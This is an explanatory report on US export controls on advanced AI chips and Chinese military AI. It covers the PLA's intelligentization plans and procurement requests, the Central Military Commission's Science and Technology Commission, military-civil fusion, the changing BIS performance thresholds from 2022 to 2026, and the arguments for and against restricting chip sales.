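# US Chip Export Controls and Chinese Military AI

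## The Chinese military's AI plans and its Science and Technology Commission

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, plans to use artificial intelligence in its weapons, command posts, intelligence work and supply system. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing the PLA's modernization as a main reason. Whether limiting chips can slow Chinese military AI depends partly on what the PLA wants AI for and where it gets the technology.

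The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the PLA. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

An *AI chip* is a processor, such as Nvidia's A100 or H200, that does the calculations for AI models. *Compute* is the processing capacity available for those calculations. *Training* a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well on a large set of examples. Training a large language model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Running* a model means giving the trained model a new input, such as a satellite image or a question, and computing the output. A single run takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, although a heavily used system can need a great deal in total. A company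 can train a model on a large cluster of chips, and a military unit can then run a copy on its own modest server.

### Intelligentized warfare

*Intelligentized warfare* is the PLA's term for warfare that uses AI in weapons, command, targeting and logistics. Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization as moving from mechanization (modern machinery) through informatization (networks and data) to intelligentization (AI and other emerging technologies). The term has become more prominent in official documents. In *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Yatsuzuka (2019) notes that China's 2015 defence white paper mentioned only war's accelerating shift towards informatization, while the 2019 white paper added that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon".

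*Mapping the Recent Trends in China's Military Modernisation* (2025), published by the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, lists the official target dates for the PLA's modernization. By 2027 the PLA is to speed up the combined development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. By 2035 it is to have largely completed its modernization, and by the middle of the century it is to be a world-class force. As worded, these goals don't specify a level of AI performance that an outsider could use to measure a delay.

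AI appeals to PLA planners because it fits their doctrine. They regard information as the decisive element of modern war. In *system destruction warfare*, a force tries to paralyse its opponent by striking what holds the opposing military together, such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. *Multi-domain precision warfare*, the PLA's core concept for finding and hitting these targets, relies on AI to help identify them.

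The most detailed public list of what the PLA wants comes from its own requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A request does not prove that the PLA received what it asked for. The study used no classified documents, largely left out robotics and autonomous vehicles, and did not count requests by purpose, so it shows the range of the PLA's aims better than the order of its priorities.

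Much of the list concerns *decision support*, meaning software that gathers and analyses information and offers a commander options. For strategic decisions, the PLA wants systems that forecast unrest, political tension and natural disasters from news, social media posts and business data. For operations, it wants help allocating resources and coordinating forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Many militaries are buying such tools, but according to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also hopes the software will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps.

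Decision support depends on *sensor fusion*, which combines readings from different instruments into one picture. The PLA's simplest requests are for AI that cleans up a weak or degraded signal from a single sensor. The PLA also wants software that locates an object by comparing readings from several sensors. The most ambitious requests are for systems that combine images from drone cameras, thermal imagers and satellites (some of them foreign-owned) and track many moving objects at once.

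*Targeting* uses the same data. American doctrine divides it into finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concern finding, fixing and tracking, and a few concern damage assessment. The PLA pays particular attention to the sea, where it wants AI that can recognize underwater objects from sonar data. American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. The PLA also wants algorithms that determine the orbits of satellites. Probasco and colleagues caution that the Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object under observation, and that some of the space requests are so short that the "algorithm" may be ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI.

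The study has less on *drone swarms*, groups of drones that coordinate their movements without a pilot for each, but it includes requests for software to command them. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a system that supports deep reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, often in simulation.

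In *cyber operations*, the PLA is experimenting with AI for both attack and defence. It has requested a platform to simulate social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away sensitive information. In *electronic warfare*, each side tries to detect, jam or imitate the other's radio and radar signals. Like sensor fusion, this requires software that can pick a useful signal out of noise, and the PLA has requested AI that processes radio-frequency data. The PLA also wants tools for what it calls the cognitive domain, meaning the beliefs and perceptions of an opponent's public and leaders. The tools include systems that generate deepfakes and systems that detect them.

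These uses need very different amounts of compute. A program that sorts sonar echoes can be small enough to train on a few chips. A system that processes world news and answers a commander's questions would normally be built around a large language model, and training one from scratch takes a large cluster. A shortage of AI chips would therefore affect some of the PLA's aims much more than others.

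### The Science and Technology Commission

The Science and Technology Commission ("the Commission") of the Central Military Commission (CMC) steers the PLA's research on emerging technology. In 1982, the CMC merged three bodies into the Commission of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, which answered to both the CMC and the State Council, China's cabinet. In April 1998, the CMC decided to create the General Armament Department, which took over the older body's technical committee. In January 2016, during a wide reorganization of the PLA, the CMC abolished the department's committee and formed the present Commission directly under itself. The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) presented this elevation as one of the reforms that put the PLA in a position to develop new concepts and capabilities.

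China's 2019 defence white paper set out the Commission's duties. *China's Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA* (Yatsuzuka, 2021) summarizes them as administering defence science and technology strategy, organizing innovation at the technological frontier, and promoting military-civil fusion in science and technology. The Commission has a General Office, an Innovation Bureau and a Science and Technology Strategy Bureau. AI is one of several technologies within its remit. The white paper also named quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things as technologies whose military use was accelerating.

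The Commission is easy to confuse with other bodies that have similar names or tasks. The Equipment Development Department, also under the Central Military Commission, buys weapons and runs a website that shows companies what the PLA wants to buy. Yatsuzuka inferred from the Commission's origins that it works with this department to turn new technologies into weapons. The Central Science and Technology Commission, formed in March 2023 and led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, is a Communist Party body that coordinates science policy across ministries, research institutes and industry. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC 2025) described its creation as part of Xi's tightening control over the whole science and technology system.

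Writers on the PLA often compare the Commission to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American agency that funds high-risk military research. The Diplomat (2020), for example, observed that the Commission lacks DARPA's name recognition. Both organizations look for military uses of frontier technology. DARPA recruits its technologists and project managers openly, and in 2021 the Commission also advertised for civilian researchers. But the Commission is also responsible for defence science strategy and military-civil fusion, which makes it more of a planning body than DARPA.

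According to press reports that Yatsuzuka cited, China modeled a different organization, the Military Science Research Steering Committee, on DARPA. The Central Military Commission set up the committee in 2017 to guide research at the Academy of Military Science and two military universities. Yatsuzuka thought that the committee leads military research in general, including basic and theoretical work, while the Science and Technology Commission concentrates on applied research for equipment. It is uncertain how closely the committee resembles DARPA. Yu Chuanxin, a specialist in military-civil fusion at the Academy of Military Science, and a co-author argued in 2018 that China did not need to imitate DARPA exactly. They saw faults in DARPA, including a poor fit with the differing demands of the military services and obstacles to passing technology on.

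The Commission's spending on AI is not public. Its duties, which include organizing innovation, give it influence over the direction of research, but they do not show how much money goes to AI or who receives it. The procurement requests are no basis for estimating the Commission's own programme either, because they come from the PLA as a whole. Most of those that Probasco and colleagues reviewed had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes.

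More is known about the Commission's leaders, because its first two directors have both fallen from official favour. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general and microwave specialist who had run the old General Armament Department committee since 2014, was director from January 2016 to 2021. Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe, his deputy from 2018, succeeded him. The Chinese magazine Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China's Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reported on 18 August that both men had lost their places in the country's leading academies without any official announcement. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had taken down Zhao's profile, and Liu's name was no longer on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list. A Chinese-language Caixin report of the same day, *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历* (2026), gave Zhao's field as information systems for command and control, which is close to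 the decision support the PLA now wants from AI. Caixin called Zhao the former director and named no successor.

On 29 October 2026 the Central Committee confirmed Zhao's expulsion from the party for serious violations of discipline and law. Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026) reported that the committee confirmed a record 33 expulsions that day, including that of Zhang Youxia, once China's highest-ranking general. The party leadership declared in Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) that it had removed serious dangers hidden within the party, the state and the military.

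The purge had already reached the top of the PLA. In late August, the removal of Zhang and another general left the Central Military Commission with two active members, including Xi, down from seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). It is unknown whether any of this has slowed or redirected the Science and Technology Commission's research, and the change of director is not evidence that it has.

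### Military-civil fusion

The Commission's third duty is *military-civil fusion*, the policy of removing barriers between the defence sector and civilian research and industry. This policy is the link between China's civilian chip purchases and its armed forces. Earlier governments discussed cooperation between the civilian and defence sectors, and Xi's administration has promoted fusion as a national strategy since 2015.

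The policy responds to a weakness in the old system, in which the PLA relied on its own institutes and on state-owned arms makers. Those companies have historically struggled to develop the technologies that intelligentization requires, and much of China's technical strength lies outside them and the PLA's institutes. Yatsuzuka put the private sector's share of Chinese research and development funding at a little under 80 percent. In 2015 and again in 2017, the government simplified the licences that private companies need for military work. The PLA also began to hire more civilian researchers. One institute of the Academy of Military Science recruited 50 in 2020 and then added more than 100 posts. Yatsuzuka saw this hiring partly as a sign that the PLA has trouble training its own experts.

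Yatsuzuka pointed to unsolved legal problems in opening a closed military to outsiders, such as how to protect the intellectual property of private companies that do military work and how to keep military information secure. Even so, IGCC reported that a broader approach, *national strategic integration*, now guides the merging of the most strategic parts of China's economy, technology, military and security systems.

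Chinese leaders worried about depending on foreign technology well before the American chip rules. In 2018 Xi argued that China could be secure only if it mastered *core technologies*, meaning those whose absence creates a bottleneck. According to Yatsuzuka, the PLA felt urgency because other developed countries held the core technologies of computing.

AI chips are a clear case of this dependence, and military-civil fusion lets the PLA benefit from chips it never buys. A civilian company can win a military contract and do the computing in its own data centre. A university can use its cluster of AI chips for a military research project. The PLA can also adapt a copy of a general-purpose model that a company trained for the commercial market. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA seeks American-designed chips directly and also uses Chinese language models trained on American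 processors.

This is why a sale to a civilian buyer in China can raise the question of military use, although the policy alone does not show that any particular buyer works for the PLA. Military use is difficult to check because a trained model can be moved without moving the chips. An inspector could find every chip in the civilian data centre named on the export papers and still not know who was using the models trained there.

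## What the US chip rules restrict and the military reasons they give

Many American export controls depend on who will receive a product and how they will use it. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export any sufficiently powerful AI chip to China, whether the recipient was a weapons laboratory or an online shop. It has since revised the rules repeatedly, closing loopholes in 2023, relaxing the treatment of some chips in January 2026, and extending the controls to rented computing in November 2026.

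### The military case in the October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons at the start of its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It wrote that China was already using advanced computing systems to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decisions, planning and logistics. BIS said China was also using them to improve autonomous military systems, such as those for radar, jamming, signals intelligence (the interception of an opponent's transmissions) and *cognitive electronic warfare*, in which software learns to recognize and counter unfamiliar radio signals.

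BIS also cited weapons design as a reason for the rules. Engineers use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight, which reduces the need for physical tests. BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve such calculations for nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles, and to analyse battlefield effects. It quoted a US intelligence assessment from April 2021 that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

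The cases BIS cited involve supercomputers more than AI. It pointed to four Chinese organizations it had restricted in 2015 over supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosive work, and five it had restricted in 2019 over very fast computing with military ties. BIS named no specific Chinese military AI system or project in its statement of reasons, but the military uses of AI it described resemble the decision support and electronic warfare software in the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues later collected.

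BIS also justified the rules on human rights grounds. It wrote that China was using AI surveillance tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for their basic rights. It also included the promotion of human rights among the interests it would weigh when judging license applications.

Officials put the military purpose first when they announced the rule. Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that the aim was to keep sensitive technologies from China's "military, intelligence, and security services".

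### From named buyers to the whole country

The older approach relied on the *Entity List*, the BIS list of foreign organizations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. The October 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the list by extending the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. A factory in Taiwan, for instance, might need a US licence to supply one of them with a chip made with American software or equipment.

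The 28 organizations include the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven national supercomputing centres. Others are civilian universities that do defence research, chip designers such as Phytium, and surveillance and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. The Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission is not among them, and BIS did not mention it in the statement of reasons. BIS based its argument on the PLA's modernization in general.

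A list works only if the exporter knows who the real user is. BIS addressed this problem most directly in the part of the rule about Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Existing law generally restricted such help only when the American knew it would contribute to a forbidden use, such as a missile programme. BIS argued that military-civil fusion weakened these controls by making it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses. It therefore required a licence for help with the most advanced chipmaking even when the American could not determine the final use.

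The same reasoning explains the country-wide control on AI chip sales, although BIS did not apply that sentence to them. A ban on sales to the PLA alone would not cover civilian chips that the PLA also uses, but the wider control also stops sales to companies with no military work.

Most applications to sell the restricted chips to China faced a *presumption of denial*, meaning that BIS would refuse them unless there was a strong reason to approve them. BIS restricted chipmaking equipment at the same time, because China could otherwise have made its own replacements. The equipment controls covered factories in China that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips above set levels of sophistication. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories also faced a presumption of denial, but BIS would judge those for factories owned by foreign multinationals *case by case*.

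### How the thresholds work

In October 2022, BIS combined two tests to separate AI chips from the processors in ordinary computers. A chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The score for processing power, which BIS now calls *total processing performance*, is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

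312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's score of 4,992 is just above the limit. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip's score from depending on which type of operation its maker advertises. The A100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, 624 trillion a second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. Nvidia also lists figures twice as high for calculations that skip some of the zeros in a model, but BIS does not count these.

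The A100's links to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met the second test as well. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for China that it could sell there without a licence. The A800 had the same processing power as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Link speed matters most in training, when many chips must keep exchanging partial results, so a cluster of A800s would lose some time to communication.

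That lasted until October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS dropped the link-speed test, so the A800's score of 4,992 was enough to restrict it. BIS also added *performance density*, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have combined several small, dense chips that each scored below 4,800. The strictest controls now applied to chips that scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.

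A lighter set of controls covered chips somewhat below those levels, starting at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside both. However, its memory was much faster than the A100's. Fast memory is especially useful for running large language models because the chip must read the model's internal numbers repeatedly as it produces an answer.

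The 2023 rule also treated the advanced AI models that chips could train as a military concern in themselves. In 2022, BIS had discussed AI mostly as one of the things that supercomputers and advanced chips make possible. The change made the number of chips in civilian hands more important to the military argument, since the PLA can adapt commercial models.

### Changes and reversals in 2024 and 2025

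In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on some high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor in an AI chip. China needs this memory to build its own competitive AI chips.

The following month, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and controlled the weights of some AI models (the internal numbers that training produces). Companies and American allies protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

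The Bureau of Industry and Security kept its military rationale after that change of policy. In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the same month, it repeated that advanced chips could support military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

The US government reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within three months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, because buyers might use it in a supercomputer there. In July it told the company that it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Neither the chip nor the published thresholds changed over those months.

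BIS also tried to close a gap in the Entity List with a September 2025 rule that extended the restrictions on listed organizations to companies that those organizations own at least half of. It suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a listing does not automatically cover an organization's subsidiaries.

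### The January 2026 rule and the H200

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

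The table shows how these limits apply to four chips, based on the manufacturers' approximate specifications. Nvidia makes three of them, and its American rival AMD makes the MI325X.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
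| MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200's score is more than three times the 2022 limit that restricted sales of the A100. The MI325X is just under the new limit, while the B200, from Nvidia's generation after the H200, is well above it.

Several conditions deal with military use. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or purposes, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No organization on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of planned remote users from China and six other countries.

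BIS also tried to control the transfer of trained models. A buyer that rents out its computing needs BIS's approval to pass the weights of models trained on the chips to a user that the application did not disclose. It also may not give a barred organization remote access to anything trained on the chips. As worded, these conditions do not cover a company that trains a model on its own chips for its own business and later publishes the weights.

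Other conditions protect American supply. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, measured in total processing performance. If Nvidia had shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, it could export at most 50,000 to China. The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample to confirm that the chips perform as the application states. The test would show whether a chip is more powerful than stated, but not who will use it in China.

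BIS called the relaxation necessary to secure the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", and named better national security as the rule's main direct benefit. In 2022, BIS had wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced computing for military purposes. The 2026 conditions are instead meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States, which allows substantial sales.

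The new policy led to little trade at first. Beijing blocked imports of the H200, and reports in July 2026 described only a few sales. In November Nvidia halted shipments. The number of chips BIS was willing to license is therefore a poor guide to the number that reached China.

### Chinese companies and rented chips abroad

The January rule applied only to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Sales to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, remained under the presumption of denial. BIS had required licences for such sales since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary was located. But the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into its own worldwide system. BIS then stopped enforcing that system, so exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

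The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* on 31 May 2026. Under the guidance, a licence is still required if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS added that legitimate data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

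Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a legal alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap in the rules to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls do not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. A company could therefore legally rent out chips that it could not have shipped to the same customer.

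On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, saying they do not pose the same threat.

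The military argument in this rule is about AI models. BIS wrote that access to so much computing could let companies train and run models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples were more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as an executive order requires. BIS described what future models could make possible, whereas in 2022 it had described what China was already doing with advanced computing.

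A large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, summed across all the chips involved. That is about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s, based on the scores in the table. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts the chips at a single data centre, or at several linked to work as one. Smaller rentals remain outside the licence requirement but could still be ample for the PLA's less demanding uses.

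The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the required reports are filed. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

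The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote this rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that this was the first time they had seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Lawyers expect disputes over rentals that began before the rule, and the law firm Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about whether those rentals were legal contestable.

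Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with computing above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to American chips. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster advised companies to comment on the threshold, among other points.

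## The arguments for and against restricting chips on military grounds

BIS has justified both its 2022 restrictions and its 2026 relaxation as good for national security. Most people in the debate agree that the PLA wants AI, but they disagree about how much American chips help the PLA get it, and about whether refusing to sell chips holds China back or pushes it to make better ones of its own.

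### Two routes from American chips to the PLA

In April 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee was about to discuss a package of bills to tighten the controls, McFaul and Bresnick published a detailed argument for restriction, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Both had worked on the earlier study of the PLA's requests for bids, and this time they drew on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the previous three years.

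They argue that American computing reaches the PLA by a direct and an indirect route. The PLA tries to buy American-designed chips or rent time on them, and it also adopts AI models that Chinese companies have already trained on such chips.

The indirect route is the reason to restrict sales to civilians. PLA units have asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. Many of these models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, these companies rather than the Chinese government build the country's most capable models. If a chip shortage slows these companies, the PLA will get its models later or have to use weaker ones.

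One objection is that the PLA may not need the newest models. Some requests are for translation, document drafting and picking out key facts from text, which an older model can do well enough. If so, slowing the companies by a year would do little to hinder the PLA on those tasks. McFaul and Bresnick point to more demanding requests, such as software to command groups of unmanned vehicles and a training ground for cyberattacks. A more capable model could make a real difference for these, although a request does not show how well any model performs the task.

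Another difficulty is *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies have reportedly distilled American models. McFaul and Bresnick count this as another way for American technology to reach the PLA but leave it aside. It matters for their argument because a company that can copy some of a rival's progress needs less computing power to reach the same level. Chip controls would then slow the progress of Chinese models less than the chip shortage suggests.

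They also acknowledge that their evidence on direct purchases is limited, since they cannot estimate from public documents how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the requests require Chinese technology. They conclude that greater access to American computing will "likely" strengthen China's military AI. They had already opposed looser controls in *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips* (Bresnick and McFaul 2025), an opinion article published in The Hill days before Trump announced the H200 decision.

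James Mulvenon of the research firm Pamir Consulting told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 that the PLA was building the core command systems of its entire military around AI, which would take vast numbers of chips and data centres (Mulvenon, 2025). He said the PLA was already designing American technology into its systems, mainly because American chips performed better and used less power than Chinese ones. In his view, orders from Beijing to buy Chinese products had not ended this reliance.

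Mulvenon attributed his account to authoritative open sources, but his short written statement gave no quantities and did not identify a deployed system that contains an American AI chip. He also cited press reports of widespread smuggling as a sign that the PLA had ready access to the most advanced chips. Those reports support his claim about what the PLA uses, but they are also evidence that the controls were not working at the time. He recommended enforcing the existing controls properly, together with allied countries.

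### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. In a July 2025 CNN interview, he argued that China's military would avoid relying on American chips because the United States could restrict access to them at any time.

In a CNN interview in July 2025, Huang said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, since Washington could cut off the supply at any time, and that China did not need them to build up its military. A cautious military planner would indeed hesitate to build a weapon around a part whose supply an enemy controls.

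Mulvenon told the Senate that industry leaders who say this are wrong, and McFaul and Bresnick quote Huang's words before listing PLA requests for Nvidia chips. The two sides may partly be talking about different uses of chips. A chip inside a deployed weapon needs replacements for decades. A laboratory that has trained a model can keep it if the supply of chips later stops, so the risk of a cut-off gives the laboratory much less reason to avoid American chips.

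Huang had earlier expressed certainty that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, but he was less definite under oath, as CBS News noted in *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). On 1 December 2026 he answered questions from two House committees for nearly 12 hours, mostly replying that he did not know or did not recall. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, Huang said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips and would defer to the government on military uses. His earlier assurances are therefore poor evidence that the PLA does not use the chips, though his testimony does not show that it does.

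His market argument does not depend on what the PLA buys. In written remarks for the same interview, Huang said that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". According to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report, he expects Nvidia's Chinese customers to turn to competitors such as Huawei if Nvidia cannot sell to them. Those competitors would gain revenue and experience, improve their chips, and eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries too. If Nvidia can sell in China, he expects developers there to keep writing their software for American chips and find it costly to switch.

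Nvidia would profit from this policy. In 2025 Huang complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U ...". This financial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it does not make them false.

Members of the Trump administration have argued along similar lines. When the government agreed to license the H20 in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Mulvenon replied in his testimony that the United States could not addict China to its technology because Beijing did not want to be addicted. He compared chips to solar power, saying that China had used subsidies, regulation and theft to drive American solar companies out of its market and then undercut them worldwide. He said China's planners intend to replace Nvidia with Huawei as soon as they can.

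Huang's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If the PLA avoids American chips because Washington might cut off the supply, Chinese companies and their government have the same reason to avoid them. Beijing's decision to block imports of the H200 suggests that it sees this danger. Huang could answer that companies, unlike armies, usually buy whatever works best today, but that applies only as long as Beijing lets them choose.

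The government's case for H200 sales overlaps with Huang's, but BIS did not adopt his claim that the PLA has no use for the chips. If that claim were correct, the rule's conditions against military use would be unnecessary.

By December 2026, Huang himself had accepted some limits. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) for the Senate Banking Committee, he said the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, but America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists his acceptance of strong licensing rules among the main points of his House testimony. The two Republican chairmen want Congress to pass an export control law before the end of the year.

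Senators of both parties were hostile to sales at the hearing on 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Huang does not want that either, but he and the senators disagree about whether commercial sales lead to it. Neither opening statement offered new evidence on this point.

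### Whether the controls reach military systems

Some critics support the military aim of the controls but doubt that the controls can achieve it. One reason is that missiles, radars and aircraft mostly run on older chips, which the BIS thresholds do not cover. Engineers fix a weapon's design years before it enters service and prefer parts with a long record of reliability. Some of the software the PLA wants, such as its sonar programs, also needs few AI chips. Huang also told CNN that China already had plenty of computing capacity for its military.

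Small numbers are also hard to stop. One PLA laboratory that McFaul and Bresnick describe asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The H100 has about the same total processing performance as the H200, so the whole order would come to roughly:

16 × 15,824 = 253,184

An order of 16 chips would fit in two ordinary servers and supply about 2 percent of the 12 million units of computing power at which BIS now requires a licence for computing rented to Chinese companies. An inspection system that caught 99 of every 100 smuggled chips might still miss an order this small, even though it would leave the companies that train China's largest models short of chips.

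Mulvenon, who supports the controls, replies that the PLA's plans for AI-driven command of an entire military require a great deal of computing. Supporters also reply that the controls can still affect the PLA through the indirect route McFaul and Bresnick describe, by slowing the civilian companies, which need thousands of chips. On this second argument, the controls can do little about the PLA's smaller projects, and the military case depends mostly on large language models and other systems that are expensive to train.

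Another argument against the controls is that they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls have given China more reason to build its own supply chain and have cost American companies revenue that pays for research. If the paper is right, the PLA could lose some computing power now but later gain a domestic supplier that Washington cannot influence.

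The usual reply is that China was seeking self-reliance long before October 2022. In 2014 the government set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking, and in 2015 it made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 industrial plan. Xi called for China to master core technologies in 2018, but he may have been responding partly to American pressure, since Washington temporarily cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts that year. The fund is better evidence because it predates the ZTE cutoff. On this view, selling chips would not persuade Beijing to abandon its plans and would only give China more computing power in the meantime.

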